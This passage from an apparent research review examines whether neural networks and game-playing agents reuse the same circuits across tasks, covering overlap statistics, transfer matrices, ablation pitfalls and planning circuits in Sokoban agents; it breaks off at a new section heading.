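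The results support shard theory's claim that past rewards predict an agent's goals. Their implications for circuits are less clear, but they partly favor reuse. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. We would expect this if the second stage kept the agent's existing navigation and changed its target. But an old goal could also persist because its circuit survives intact beside a new one, and Brown and Young measured only behaviour.

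They also used one training run per agent and a single type of network. Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow star had relied on colour. Which rule an agent learns may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

### Learning the same function twice

The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from networks that learned without rewards. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze trained networks and searched for the weights needed for each task, using the same kind of mask that Liu and colleagues later applied to their underwater agent. They masked weights rather than units because two computations can use the same units but different weights.

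In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned a separate adder for each sum, although a single adder could have done both. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. The separation was less clean in a feedforward network, where the same test left accuracy at 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

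An experiment with handwritten digits gave a similar result. The researchers trained a network on a series of tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in a different way. The network used mostly new weights for each task until it ran out of free ones, although it could have learned a new first layer to unscramble the pixels and reused its existing later layers.

Csordás and colleagues also tested networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They found weights that the networks needed only for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed every combination. These networks resemble an agent with many local rules.

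Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same operation twice because reusing it requires difficult routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to deliver the second pair of numbers in the same form as the first, then send the answer to a different place. This seems hard for ordinary networks to learn.

Csordás and colleagues also trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The subnetworks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the computations are.

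That could explain why their results differ from those of Driscoll and colleagues, whose networks shared mechanisms even when they had spare capacity. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all used the same input and output format, as did the tasks of Liu and colleagues. A network that plays both Maze and Heist would also use the same pixel input and outputs for both games, so we should expect its circuits for the two games to overlap, especially near the input and output. The masks give us much less reason to expect a single route-finder in the middle layers.

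### One task, several mechanisms

If a task can be performed in several ways, similarity between two environments is weaker evidence that an agent uses the same mechanism in both. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes mostly from comparisons of separately trained networks.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for circuits in three language models on four tasks. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. All three models scored the right name above the wrong one almost every time. Xu selected candidate circuits by their attention patterns and then ablated each one. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that attend to the previous word reduced accuracy by 82 percentage points. Ablating the corresponding heads increased accuracy by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 points in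 OLMoE 1B-7B, where other circuits mattered most.

Across the 12 combinations of task and model, no two had the same most important circuit with a similar effect size. But in OLMoE, the previous-token heads were the most important circuit in three of the four tasks. Ablating them reduced accuracy by 6, 58 and 38 points, although the 6-point drop was barely larger than the drop from ablating the next most important circuit. This is recurrence within one model, as the reuse view predicts, but the first result excludes it because the effects differ in size.

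The three models also differ in their architecture or training data, which could explain why they use different circuits. Studies of small recurrent networks control for these differences better. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzed 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. Networks can perform a task equally well with very different internal solutions, which they call solution degeneracy. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), some aspects of the mechanism persisted across training runs while others varied, so researchers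 can't determine from one trained agent which of its circuits another run would reproduce.

Other networks show much less variety. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to add up whichever of two noisy input streams a cue indicated. The networks started from different random weights at four scales, and all learned the same solution. To get a different one, the researchers had to penalise new networks for resembling those already trained.

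All 40 networks learned the same solution, which is hard to classify as shared or separate. Adding up a stream is the same computation whichever stream the cue selects. Yet each network used two lines of approximate fixed points, one for each cue, and its activity quickly moved to the region for the current cue. A researcher would probably report two mechanisms after comparing activity under the two cues, but might report only one after comparing weights, because both lines arise from the same recurrent weight matrix.

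## The view that overlap between circuits cannot settle the question

In Qian and Pehlevan's networks, the number of mechanisms a researcher finds depends on what the researcher compares. People who hold the third view think this problem is widespread. They claim that the usual evidence, a count of the components that two circuits share, can't be used to determine whether agents reuse circuits, and they take no position on whether agents do.

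The number of shared components can mislead in either direction. Two circuits may share many components because both are large, or because the agent needs those components for everything it does. They may share few because several circuits in the network can do the same job and the search happened to return different ones.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose a network has N components and two circuits each contain k of them, chosen at random. Each member of the first circuit has a probability of k/N of also being in the second. Since the first circuit has k members, the two circuits share on average

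k × k/N = k²/N

components. Researchers usually report overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

In a network of 200 components, two random circuits of 40 share 8 on average. They contain 72 different components between them, so their Jaccard index is 8/72, or 0.11. Two random circuits of 160 share 128 components out of 192 on average, which gives an index of 0.67. Circuits of that size must overlap, because only 40 components lie outside the first circuit, so the second must take at least 120 from inside it. For circuits of 40, an index of 0.67 would mean sharing 32 components, four times the number we would expect by chance.

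More generally, if two random circuits each contain a fraction f of the network, their expected index is about f/(2 − f). Weakly pruned masks keep most of the weights, so they overlap heavily by chance. Liu and colleagues learned four MiniGrid masks and found that 97% of the weights kept by at least one mask were common to all four. If each mask had kept a random 87% of the weights, that figure would have been about 58%.

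Overlap above chance isn't enough either, because the chance formula holds only if every component is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that 30 of the 200 components form a generic core shared by every circuit, and that each circuit of 40 adds 10 others at random. Two such circuits share about 30.6 components on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.62. That is far above the chance value of 0.11, even though the circuits overlap only by chance outside the core. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between circuits for unrelated behaviours.

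### Different circuits for one computation

Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for circuits in language models while keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each model saw five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The rule for copying a word is the same whether the word is rare or common. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

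They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. For each model and condition, they generated three separate sets of examples and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The search covered the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately). It applied resample ablation to one connection at a time, using corrupted examples in which random words replaced the repeated five, and dropped the connection if the model's output barely changed.

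The circuits initially looked specialised, as if the models copied rare and common words with partly different machinery. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands. The difference was small (0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index) but statistically reliable. In the largest model, on average only 27% of the connections appeared in all five conditions. Rare words also had larger circuits than common words in the four larger models.

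But circuits from repeated searches within one band differed almost as much. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average index of 0.385, and circuits from different bands averaged 0.366. Only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band. Even so, a circuit found with one set of examples did about as well on another set from the same band. The search seems to have returned one of several circuits that worked equally well, and small changes in the examples could affect which one.

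### The transfer matrix

Makou and colleagues tested every circuit on every band to find out whether the differences between bands mattered. In the resulting transfer matrix, each row is a circuit found in one condition and each column is a condition used to test it, so the diagonal shows how each circuit scores in its own condition. If two conditions use separate mechanisms, scores should be much lower off the diagonal. If they use the same mechanism, the circuits should score well in both conditions, even if they share few connections.

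In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own band and 86–95% on the others. (These entries are plain accuracies. For games with different maximum scores, such as Maze and Heist, the recovery R would make a better entry.)

The matrix wasn't symmetric, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections that the smaller ones used. When the main tests were repeated on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, rare words did not have consistently larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

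Next, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those they classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, whereas adding the same number of random connections gained about one point. They call the ratio of the two gains transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

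It was 97% in the largest model and at least 81% in all five. This test is probably less direct than it sounds, because in each model the gain on the circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit. The added connections therefore seem to have included some shared by two, three or four conditions, as well as those unique to one.

By itself, the strict common core, which contained only connections found in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and just 14% in the largest. When the researchers also kept connections that appeared in three or four conditions, the core recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. They left out the smallest model because it was already poor at the task. A connection can drop out of the strict core because one search happened to take a different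 route, so a researcher who keeps only the connections shared by the Maze and Heist circuits may greatly underestimate how much the agent reuses.

The testing method can also create the opposite error. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from an attention head to a later block. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection, while source-level evaluation keeps everything the head sends to any later component. In the largest model, the strict core scored 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation. A Maze circuit tested at the source level might therefore appear to work in Heist because of connections outside the circuit.

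Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They replaced the model's internal state at the final position with the state from another example, and checked whether the model then predicted that example's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time. Using an example from a different band instead of the same one changed this rate by at most 0.4 points.

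These results don't rule out slight specialisation. The circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed activity with zeros, but that also left the larger models close to chance, where an advantage would be hard to see. When they used average activity instead, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%, although the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The search kept or dropped each connection at all text positions together, so it couldn't detect bands that used the same connection at different positions.

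A change in word frequency is also much milder than a change of game. It is closer to giving a Maze player mazes with unusual colours than to giving it Heist. The study shows that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, but it doesn't show that an agent would use one mechanism for both games.

### Components that matter for everything

Li and Subramani found the opposite problem: components recur, but we learn little from them about the task. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

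They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks and once with individual neurons. The two numbers in each cell below come from two methods of estimating a component's effect, EAP-IG and RelP:

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | 89%, 78% | 4%, 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit was the task's own rather than another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

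The heads and blocks recurred reliably but were barely specific to their task, while the neurons were much more specific but rarely recurred from one example to the next. Features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. A researcher could therefore report strong recurrence or almost none in the same network, depending on the size of the components they chose to compare.

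The overlap also depended on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. If someone used one method in Maze and another in Heist, the change of method could easily affect the overlap more than the change of game.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. These 17 components look like parts of a generic core. Earlier researchers found that two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and interpreted the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that the same overlap would appear if every task needed those heads.

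They did find an exception when they compared pairs of tasks and ablated the components that belonged to only one task in each pair. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So even heads and blocks can contain mechanisms largely specific to one task, although a simple overlap score would not reveal them.

### More than one correct circuit

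Makou and colleagues could only sample the circuits in their models. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every circuit. They studied identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network without the other neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

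Each circuit could also be interpreted in many ways. For instance, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers interpreted a circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each.

Interventions didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. They patched these neurons with activity from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings onto groups of neurons in the network.

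The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for research on agents that play several games, because the extra demands may leave fewer possible interpretations for each game.

The counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, more sophisticated models may not have the same problem, but think that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

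### When removing one part misleads

Ablation can mislead researchers even when they test every part of a network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders and was produced by an evolutionary algorithm instead of the usual gradient-based training. It scored an average of 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

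The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection separately. Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other connection.

Neuron 0 selected the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excited it, and its connection to itself suppressed it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 overrode the neurons for other actions, and the player stopped moving and shooting. When the researchers also removed the input from neuron −4, performance recovered, because neuron 0 no longer received the excitation that let it override the others. Removing only the input from neuron −4 made no difference, because the self-connection was already suppressing neuron 0.

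To detect such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in score that a part makes when it joins a random set of the other parts. They then measured how pairs of parts interact:

I = γ(i and j together) − γ(i when j is absent) − γ(j when i is absent)

where γ is a Shapley value. If I is positive, the two parts contribute more together than separately. If it is negative, their contributions overlap.

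If an agent has two route-finders and either one is enough to score 1, removing one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it to 0. Together they contribute 1, and each contributes 1 when the other is absent, so I is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few strongly redundant pairs of connections in their network, but the strongest interaction was positive, between the two connections to neuron 0.

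This creates a problem for claims about recurrence. Suppose the same network played a second game in which neuron −4 was never active. The self-connection would be essential in the first game but have no effect in the second. A researcher who relied on ablation would list it only in the first game's circuit, even though the wiring was the same in both games and the connection would have worked the same way in the second if neuron −4 had been active.

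Shapley values also have weaknesses. They average over many heavily damaged versions of the network, which may work differently from the intact one. The number of combinations of parts doubles with each part added, so researchers can test only a sample of them in larger networks.

### What transfer and interventions can still separate

The question may still have an answer. To check that their tests would not find transfer everywhere, Makou and colleagues built a case in which they knew that the mechanisms were different. They trained ten small networks on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy whatever followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the word in a table it had memorised during training.

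Seven networks learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different machinery. In six of the seven, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not memory, and ablating the MLP blocks there had the opposite effect. They then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on those six. The table compares the results with those for the largest Pythia model. Its first row uses the chance formula for Pythia and the researchers' own baseline for the small networks:

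| | Rare and common words | Two known rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from circuit size | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy in the circuit's own condition | 88% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy in another condition | 86% | 58% |
| Transfer efficiency | 97% | −6% |

The two-rule networks had to choose between the two rules' answers, so chance was 50%. Their circuits for different rules overlapped more than expected from size alone, even though the rules used different mechanisms. The Pythia circuits for different bands overlapped fairly little, even though they were nearly interchangeable. No obvious cut-off for overlap would have classified both cases correctly, but the transfer tests clearly distinguished them.

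Overlap was more useful when the researchers compared it with the overlap between repeated searches in one condition. It hardly changed between frequency bands but fell sharply between rules. Comparisons between pairs of tasks may also be informative. In *Double-Scoring* (2026), masks over a single frozen network often overlapped heavily when the tasks were related, and the overlap seemed greater for tasks the researchers judged more similar. But similar tasks may share inputs and outputs as well as computations, and Csordás and colleagues favoured shared inputs and outputs as the explanation for overlap in their own networks.

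Transfer tests also avoid part of the identifiability problem. A researcher can test whether circuits that work in Maze also work in Heist without finding the only correct circuit for Maze. If repeated searches in Maze return ten different circuits and all ten recover most of the agent's performance in Heist, the differences between them matter little. If all ten fail in Heist while circuits found in Heist succeed, the agent probably uses at least some separate mechanisms in the two environments.

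A successful transfer does not show what the circuit is doing. The Maze circuit might work in Heist because it contains a shared route-finder, or because it is large enough to include a separate one for each game. Ablating the Maze route-finder can help distinguish these cases, since it should impair performance in Heist only if the route-finder is shared. Patching can then test whether the shared part carries the same information in both games. But Méloux and colleagues found that two explanations can pass the same intervention tests, so these tests can only decide between hypotheses that predict different results.

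Most of this evidence comes from language models, and the rest comes from a few very small networks. Only the Space Invaders player acts in a game, and Fakhar and Hilgetag studied it in just that one game. In the language-model experiments, the researchers chose every input in advance and scored a single answer. In a game, one wrong move changes every later screen, so a low score in an agent's transfer matrix could come from a missing mechanism or from a single early mistake.

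## What happens to known circuits when an agent's levels change

Researchers have tested circuits directly in agents that play Maze, Heist and the puzzle game Sokoban. Nearly all of these experiments change the level but not the game. This is an easier test than moving an agent from Maze to Heist, but a circuit that stops working on new levels of its own game is unlikely to work in another game. The way it fails can also show what the circuit does.

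Some recurrence across levels comes from the architecture. In a convolutional network, a channel that responds to cheese in one corner of the screen should also respond to cheese in another. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that later layers use that response the same way everywhere, and checking this requires an intervention.

### Eleven channels in different mazes

When Mini and colleagues swapped the activity of their eleven cheese-tracking channels between mazes, the agent's choice at a fork depended on where the cheese was in the donor maze. An earlier analysis by the same team gave a less tidy result. They measured how much the swap changed the agent's action probabilities across the whole maze, averaged over 30 mazes, and repeated it with eleven channels that didn't seem to track the cheese:

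| | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in different places |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels, as expected. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so these channels may also carry information about the walls or the mouse. One team member thought the numbers were somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted. The researchers also noted that they had probably picked channels with large effects on the agent's actions in general, and that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few squares. The later test covered only forks and separated the two conditions much more clearly (40% against 11%).

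Another experiment shows how an intervention can fail on a new level even if the circuit is intact. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector while the agent played that maze, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Subtracting it in a different maze usually did nothing, but it worked if the cheese was in the same place, and often if it was nearby. The vector was specific to the cheese's location, so it had nothing to cancel when the cheese was somewhere else. Someone who patched activity from Maze into Heist and saw no response would have to rule out this kind of mismatch before concluding that the two games use different circuits.

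Raising a single number in channel 55 reliably steered the agent to squares in the upper right of the maze and less reliably to squares elsewhere, although the researchers judged this by eye at the time. The real cheese also influenced the agent more when it was near the top-right corner, its usual place in training. So even within one game, the same channels track the cheese all over the maze but influence the agent's actions more in some places than in others. Channel 42 seemed to steer the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

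### Several targets in Heist

Researchers later studied a network trained only on Heist. It had five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and it learned from an unlimited supply of generated levels. Each level had up to three keys, which the agent always had to collect in the order blue, green, red before collecting the gem.

To see how the network represented its targets, they built a T-shaped maze and placed one of four objects at the end of one arm, keeping the agent's path the same for each. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. As the agent walked, a channel's average activity rose and fell in nearly the same pattern for every object, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

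The researchers then put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Normally it went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went to the green key in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52%. This suggests that the overall strength of the activity helps to select the target, but not on a simple scale, because in the second layer they had to add 0.3 to send the agent to the red key, which worked in 75% of trials.

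The negative activity in these channels was strong in parts of the maze where the agent still had something to collect, and it moved towards zero as the agent collected each object. The average activity of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. When the researchers set the activity to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth. When they then shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever was in them. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

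These channels therefore seem to mark places the agent still has to visit, and the network uses them for both keys and the gem. The experiment with zeros is the best evidence, because zero is within the channels' normal range. Some of the other interventions pushed activity far outside that range, where an agent may respond in ways it never would in ordinary play.

In Maze, dedicated channels tracked the cheese, whereas in Heist the channels were shared among several targets. The number of targets might explain the sharing, but the two networks were also trained separately, on different levels, and had different numbers of layers, and any of these differences could be responsible. The details of individual channels in the Heist network also drifted between checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), so even one training run does not give a stable list of channels to look for.

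### Plans in Sokoban

Studies of Sokoban agents provide more detailed evidence. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agents use an architecture called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which combines convolution with a memory. It has three layers of 32 channels each and runs them all three times before every move. The researchers call each run a tick. DRC agents are model-free, meaning nobody builds a model of the game into them or trains them to predict what happens next.

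Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent nevertheless forms plans. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes were given only the network's activity at that square, and they did far better than probes given the corresponding part of the board itself.

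To check whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. A probe has a vector wₖ for each answer k, such as "left". Adding this vector to the network's activity g at square (x, y) pushes the plan for that square towards k:

g′(x,y) = g(x,y) + wₖ

They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that led along it. In some levels the agent had to walk along one of the routes, and in others it had to push a box along one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated it with vectors from untrained probes:

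| Layer changed | Walking route | Walking route, untrained probe | Pushing route | Pushing route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's plans clearly affected what it did in different layouts. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the levels vary less than 200 separate designs would. They also give examples of the agent forming plans in levels with extra boxes, levels where walls appear and disappear, and levels where the agent itself is missing. These examples are closer to a change of rules, but they are only illustrations, and the interventions in the table did not use them.

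Bush and colleagues also report evidence that DRC agents plan in another game, Mini PacMan. This supports recurrence only if someone shows that the same components do the planning in both games, because an agent could use a different circuit in each. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the chess network Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. Their finding makes planning circuits in games more plausible in general but doesn't link the chess network's circuit to any other game.

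Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on another DRC agent. Their probe for boxes predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers then tested the probes on hard levels from a standard collection. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed the activity h just enough to raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level α:

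h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. If the score is already above α, the formula changes nothing.

At an average step, changing the box plan altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, while changing the agent's own planned path did so in only 7.1%. These figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7% when the researchers counted a case as a success if at least one alternative direction worked.

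So the agent's planned path had a strong effect in one study and hardly any in the other. The studies trained their agents separately and defined success differently, since Bush and colleagues kept intervening over many steps and scored the whole route. But the levels probably explain part of the difference. Later work on the second agent found that the channels for its own path affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In the walking-route levels, the agent has to walk somewhere before it can push anything, so those channels play an unusually large role. The same part of the same kind of agent can therefore look essential or almost irrelevant depending on the test levels.

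### How the Sokoban agent builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a circuit in a game-playing agent among these studies. The researchers examined all 96 channels of the agent from the 2024 study and found that they didn't need probes, because single channels already contained the plan. If a box is on a square where a "push right" channel is active, the agent will push the box right when it gets there. The researchers call these path channels. Of the 96, 20 represent the paths of boxes, 10 the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

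Suppose a target is two squares below a box and two squares to its right. The network connects them roughly as follows:

1. Filters that read the screen detect the box and the target. They activate a few squares next to each of them in the path channels.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, spread this activity one square at a time. In the "push down" channel, the path grows downwards from the box. In the "push right" channel, it grows backwards from the target, towards the left.
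3. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn a corner. These are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so the network favours going straight until something blocks the way.
4. Walls and targets add negative activity, which stops the path from growing through or past them.
5. If a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative activity back along it. This erases the last part of the path and lets another route grow.
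6. When two directions compete for one square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.
7. Separate channels pick out the move at the agent's current position and spread it across the whole grid. The final layers turn this into an action.

The researchers checked several of these steps by intervening on the network. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and the network kept both routes active instead of choosing one. To test the fifth step, they looked for moments in 512 levels when a planned path faded next to a square with negative activity, and made that activity positive. This stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold distant plans, and in 48.9% in the channels that hold immediate ones. Negative activity in the second group also comes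 from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

They also tested how much the agent depends on the path channels. To keep the later layers' input close to normal, they erased only what a channel had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute its activity from the current screen. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the agent relies on the path channels for its stored plans, although it doesn't test specificity.

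In another test, they edited the path channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, slightly better than the earlier probe, and in 53.2% for the agent's own path. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked in about 99% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of planning because those channels are almost at the output.

Knowing the mechanism also helps to interpret changes in behaviour. The agent usually takes the shortest route, but Taufeeque and colleagues think it doesn't need to compare the lengths of routes to do so. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects first and then suppresses its rivals. They tested this on a level with a route of 7 squares and another of 13, starting the network with both routes already planned except for the last two squares of each. The agent took the longer route. When they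 left three squares of the longer route unplanned and two of the shorter one, it took the shorter route. Someone who watched only the behaviour might think that the agent's goal had changed between the two tests, although the same circuit produced both choices.

The account is incomplete because researchers can't yet explain how the agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan to save steps. Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it chooses for no obvious reason. A full understanding of the circuit should let us predict both behaviors.

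Separate training runs also provide indirect evidence. The researchers trained four more networks of the same kind on Sokoban and automatically labelled their channels by how well each one predicted future moves. All four networks had path channels and plan extension kernels, and most had a clear pattern of competition between directions. The counts are approximate, because the automatic labels only partly matched the manual ones on the original network. But the result suggests that this architecture tends to learn this solution in this game. The researchers warn that other architectures or games may produce something quite different.

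### Larger boards

Changing the board's size is a harder test than changing its layout, because the agent trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls. The convolutional part of the network can run on a board of any size, but the final layers can't. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced those layers with a much smaller readout that predicts the next action. On ordinary boards, its predictions matched the original agent's actions about 78% of the time.

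They tried this modified agent on a separate collection of levels:

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The agent solved some boards much larger than any in its training, the largest with three to four times the usual area and number of boxes. It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from size, because larger levels may also be harder in other ways and the new readout makes its own errors. The experiment also ran the entire convolutional part of the network, so it doesn't by itself show that the planning circuit was responsible for the successes.

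The researchers also built simpler zig-zag levels, which made the failure easier to interpret. These levels are long, winding corridors that require a long plan but few choices of route. The agent solved them up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upward, even with extra computation time before moving.

Activity in the path channels showed why in the 2025 study. On large boards, this activity weakened as a path grew longer, and the plan faded after about 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the kernel weights only strong enough for the distances in the training levels.

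How far activity travels can be very sensitive to the size of the weights. Suppose, as a toy example, that each step passes on 80% of the activity. About 11% is left after 10 squares, and about 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on at each step to 96%, so about 29% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activity grows about thirtyfold over the same distance. The real network won't follow these numbers, because its activity is limited and its many channels interact, but the pattern is similar.

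Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of a level that requires backtracking. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

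This is unusually strong evidence that the same circuit still operates when conditions change. The researchers traced the same channels on the larger board, saw how they failed, and fixed the failure by strengthening the connections they had identified. A separate mechanism for large boards would not have failed in this way, and strengthening the old circuit would probably not have repaired it. However, the agent succeeded on the largest boards only after the researchers changed its weights. With the original weights, the circuit was still present there but did not produce the behaviour. A transfer matrix with only the original agent's scores would show that failure but not the partial reuse.

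The success is also limited evidence that the kernels would work in other games, because Sokoban's rules are the same on every board. A box that moves right always ends up one square to the right. The kernels encode that fact, so they remain correct when the board grows. In a game where objects slide until they hit something, the same kernels would predict the wrong squares, however strong they were.

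### A small memory circuit

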